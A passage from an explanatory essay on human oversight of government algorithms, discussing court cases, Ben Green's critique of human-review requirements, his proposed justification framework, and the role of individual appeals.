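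So far, courts have been more willing to accept an alert as one fact among several than as sufficient grounds on its own. In *United States v. Rickmon* (2020), police responded to a gunshot-detection alert on an Illinois street before dawn, and an officer stopped the only car he saw leaving. A federal appeals court upheld the stop because there had also been emergency calls and the officer had arrived within minutes, but it doubted that one alert would have been enough. The judge in Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit took the same view of an arrest based only on face recognition.

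### Green's case against human oversight

All these rules assume that a person can correct a machine. Green collected 41 laws, guidelines and other official documents about human oversight of government algorithms and compared that assumption with the evidence. Twenty of the documents restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input.

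He finds that none of these approaches works well. Restrictions on solely automated decisions miss most of the controversial systems, because a human already makes the final decision in those. They also encourage offices to add a person who changes nothing. Discretion does not help if people tend to override good predictions and accept bad ones. Under documents that require meaningful input, reviewers should be free to disagree with the algorithm, understand it and weigh all relevant information. But in several experiments explanations made people trust wrong answers more, and training did not eliminate automation bias.

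Green's second objection is that oversight makes poor tools acceptable. A vendor can advertise an algorithm as more objective than officials, then point to those officials when someone questions its safety. Austria's employment service, for example, praised its algorithm's precision but called it only a "second opinion" when people criticised it. After the arrest of Robert Williams, Detroit's police chief blamed a "horrible investigation". Green thinks the chief and the vendors bear more of the responsibility, because they chose to use a technology that the chief said was usually wrong.

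Green would make agencies justify an algorithm before they use it. He would rule out some uses, such as face recognition by police, however accurate the tool. For other uses, the agency would assess how much discretion the decision needs and how far rigorous, public tests show that the algorithm deserves trust.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
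| Algorithm deserves little trust | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| Algorithm deserves much trust | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows a benefit |

If the agency wants people and the algorithm to work together, it must first show in experiments that they do so successfully. It would begin with members of the public, who are cheap to recruit, then test the officials who would use the tool, and keep monitoring them afterwards. It would also publish its case and wait for approval. Green models this on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's permission before they use surveillance technology.

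This would have exposed the problem with the four-minute reviews before anyone lost a payment. But the evidence on overrides is less one-sided than Green's survey suggests. The judge in Dane County did at least as well as the PSA, and emergency doctors knew things that their score left out. Green also says that if an algorithm ignores something relevant, the agency should add it or stop using the algorithm. An office can't add every rare fact that might matter, and giving up a good model because it lacks a field for misfiled letters would help nobody. Public approval also has limits, since a council may approve a system whose mistakes fall on people who seldom vote.

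### What individual review is good for

The best defence of individual review is that the person affected often knows something that neither the official nor the machine does. This holds even if officials are no better at judging than the machine. The claimant with the namesake could clear up the mistake in one phone call, provided somebody has the power to act on what she says. In most of the experiments that trouble Green, people judged an algorithm's output without hearing from the person affected, so the results are weaker evidence against appeals than against routine sign-off.

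Green replies that appeals put the burden on people who have already been harmed and may not know how to complain. The 168 honest claimants who never object illustrate this. An office can reduce their number by writing to people before it stops their payments, and by naming the employer whose reported wages caused the flag. Because silence is not evidence of fraud, the office would still have to investigate some of the people who don't answer.

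A right to contest a decision is narrower than a right to have a human make it. Green cites the legal scholar Aziz Huq, who argues that a general right to human decisions may be unwise and proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. Green also cites Reuben Binns, who argues that some decisions need human judgment because they depend on ethics and context. Huq's doubts are reasonable, since human decisions can be as opaque and biased as machine decisions, and a person who insists on a human may get a worse decision.

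But calibration is measured across many decisions, so a perfectly calibrated model can still score a claimant using another woman's wages. Sometimes a clerk can correct the record and rerun the model, and the claimant doesn't need a human decision. If the model can't take her evidence into account, rerunning it will produce the same score, and only a person can decide how much weight to give the evidence.
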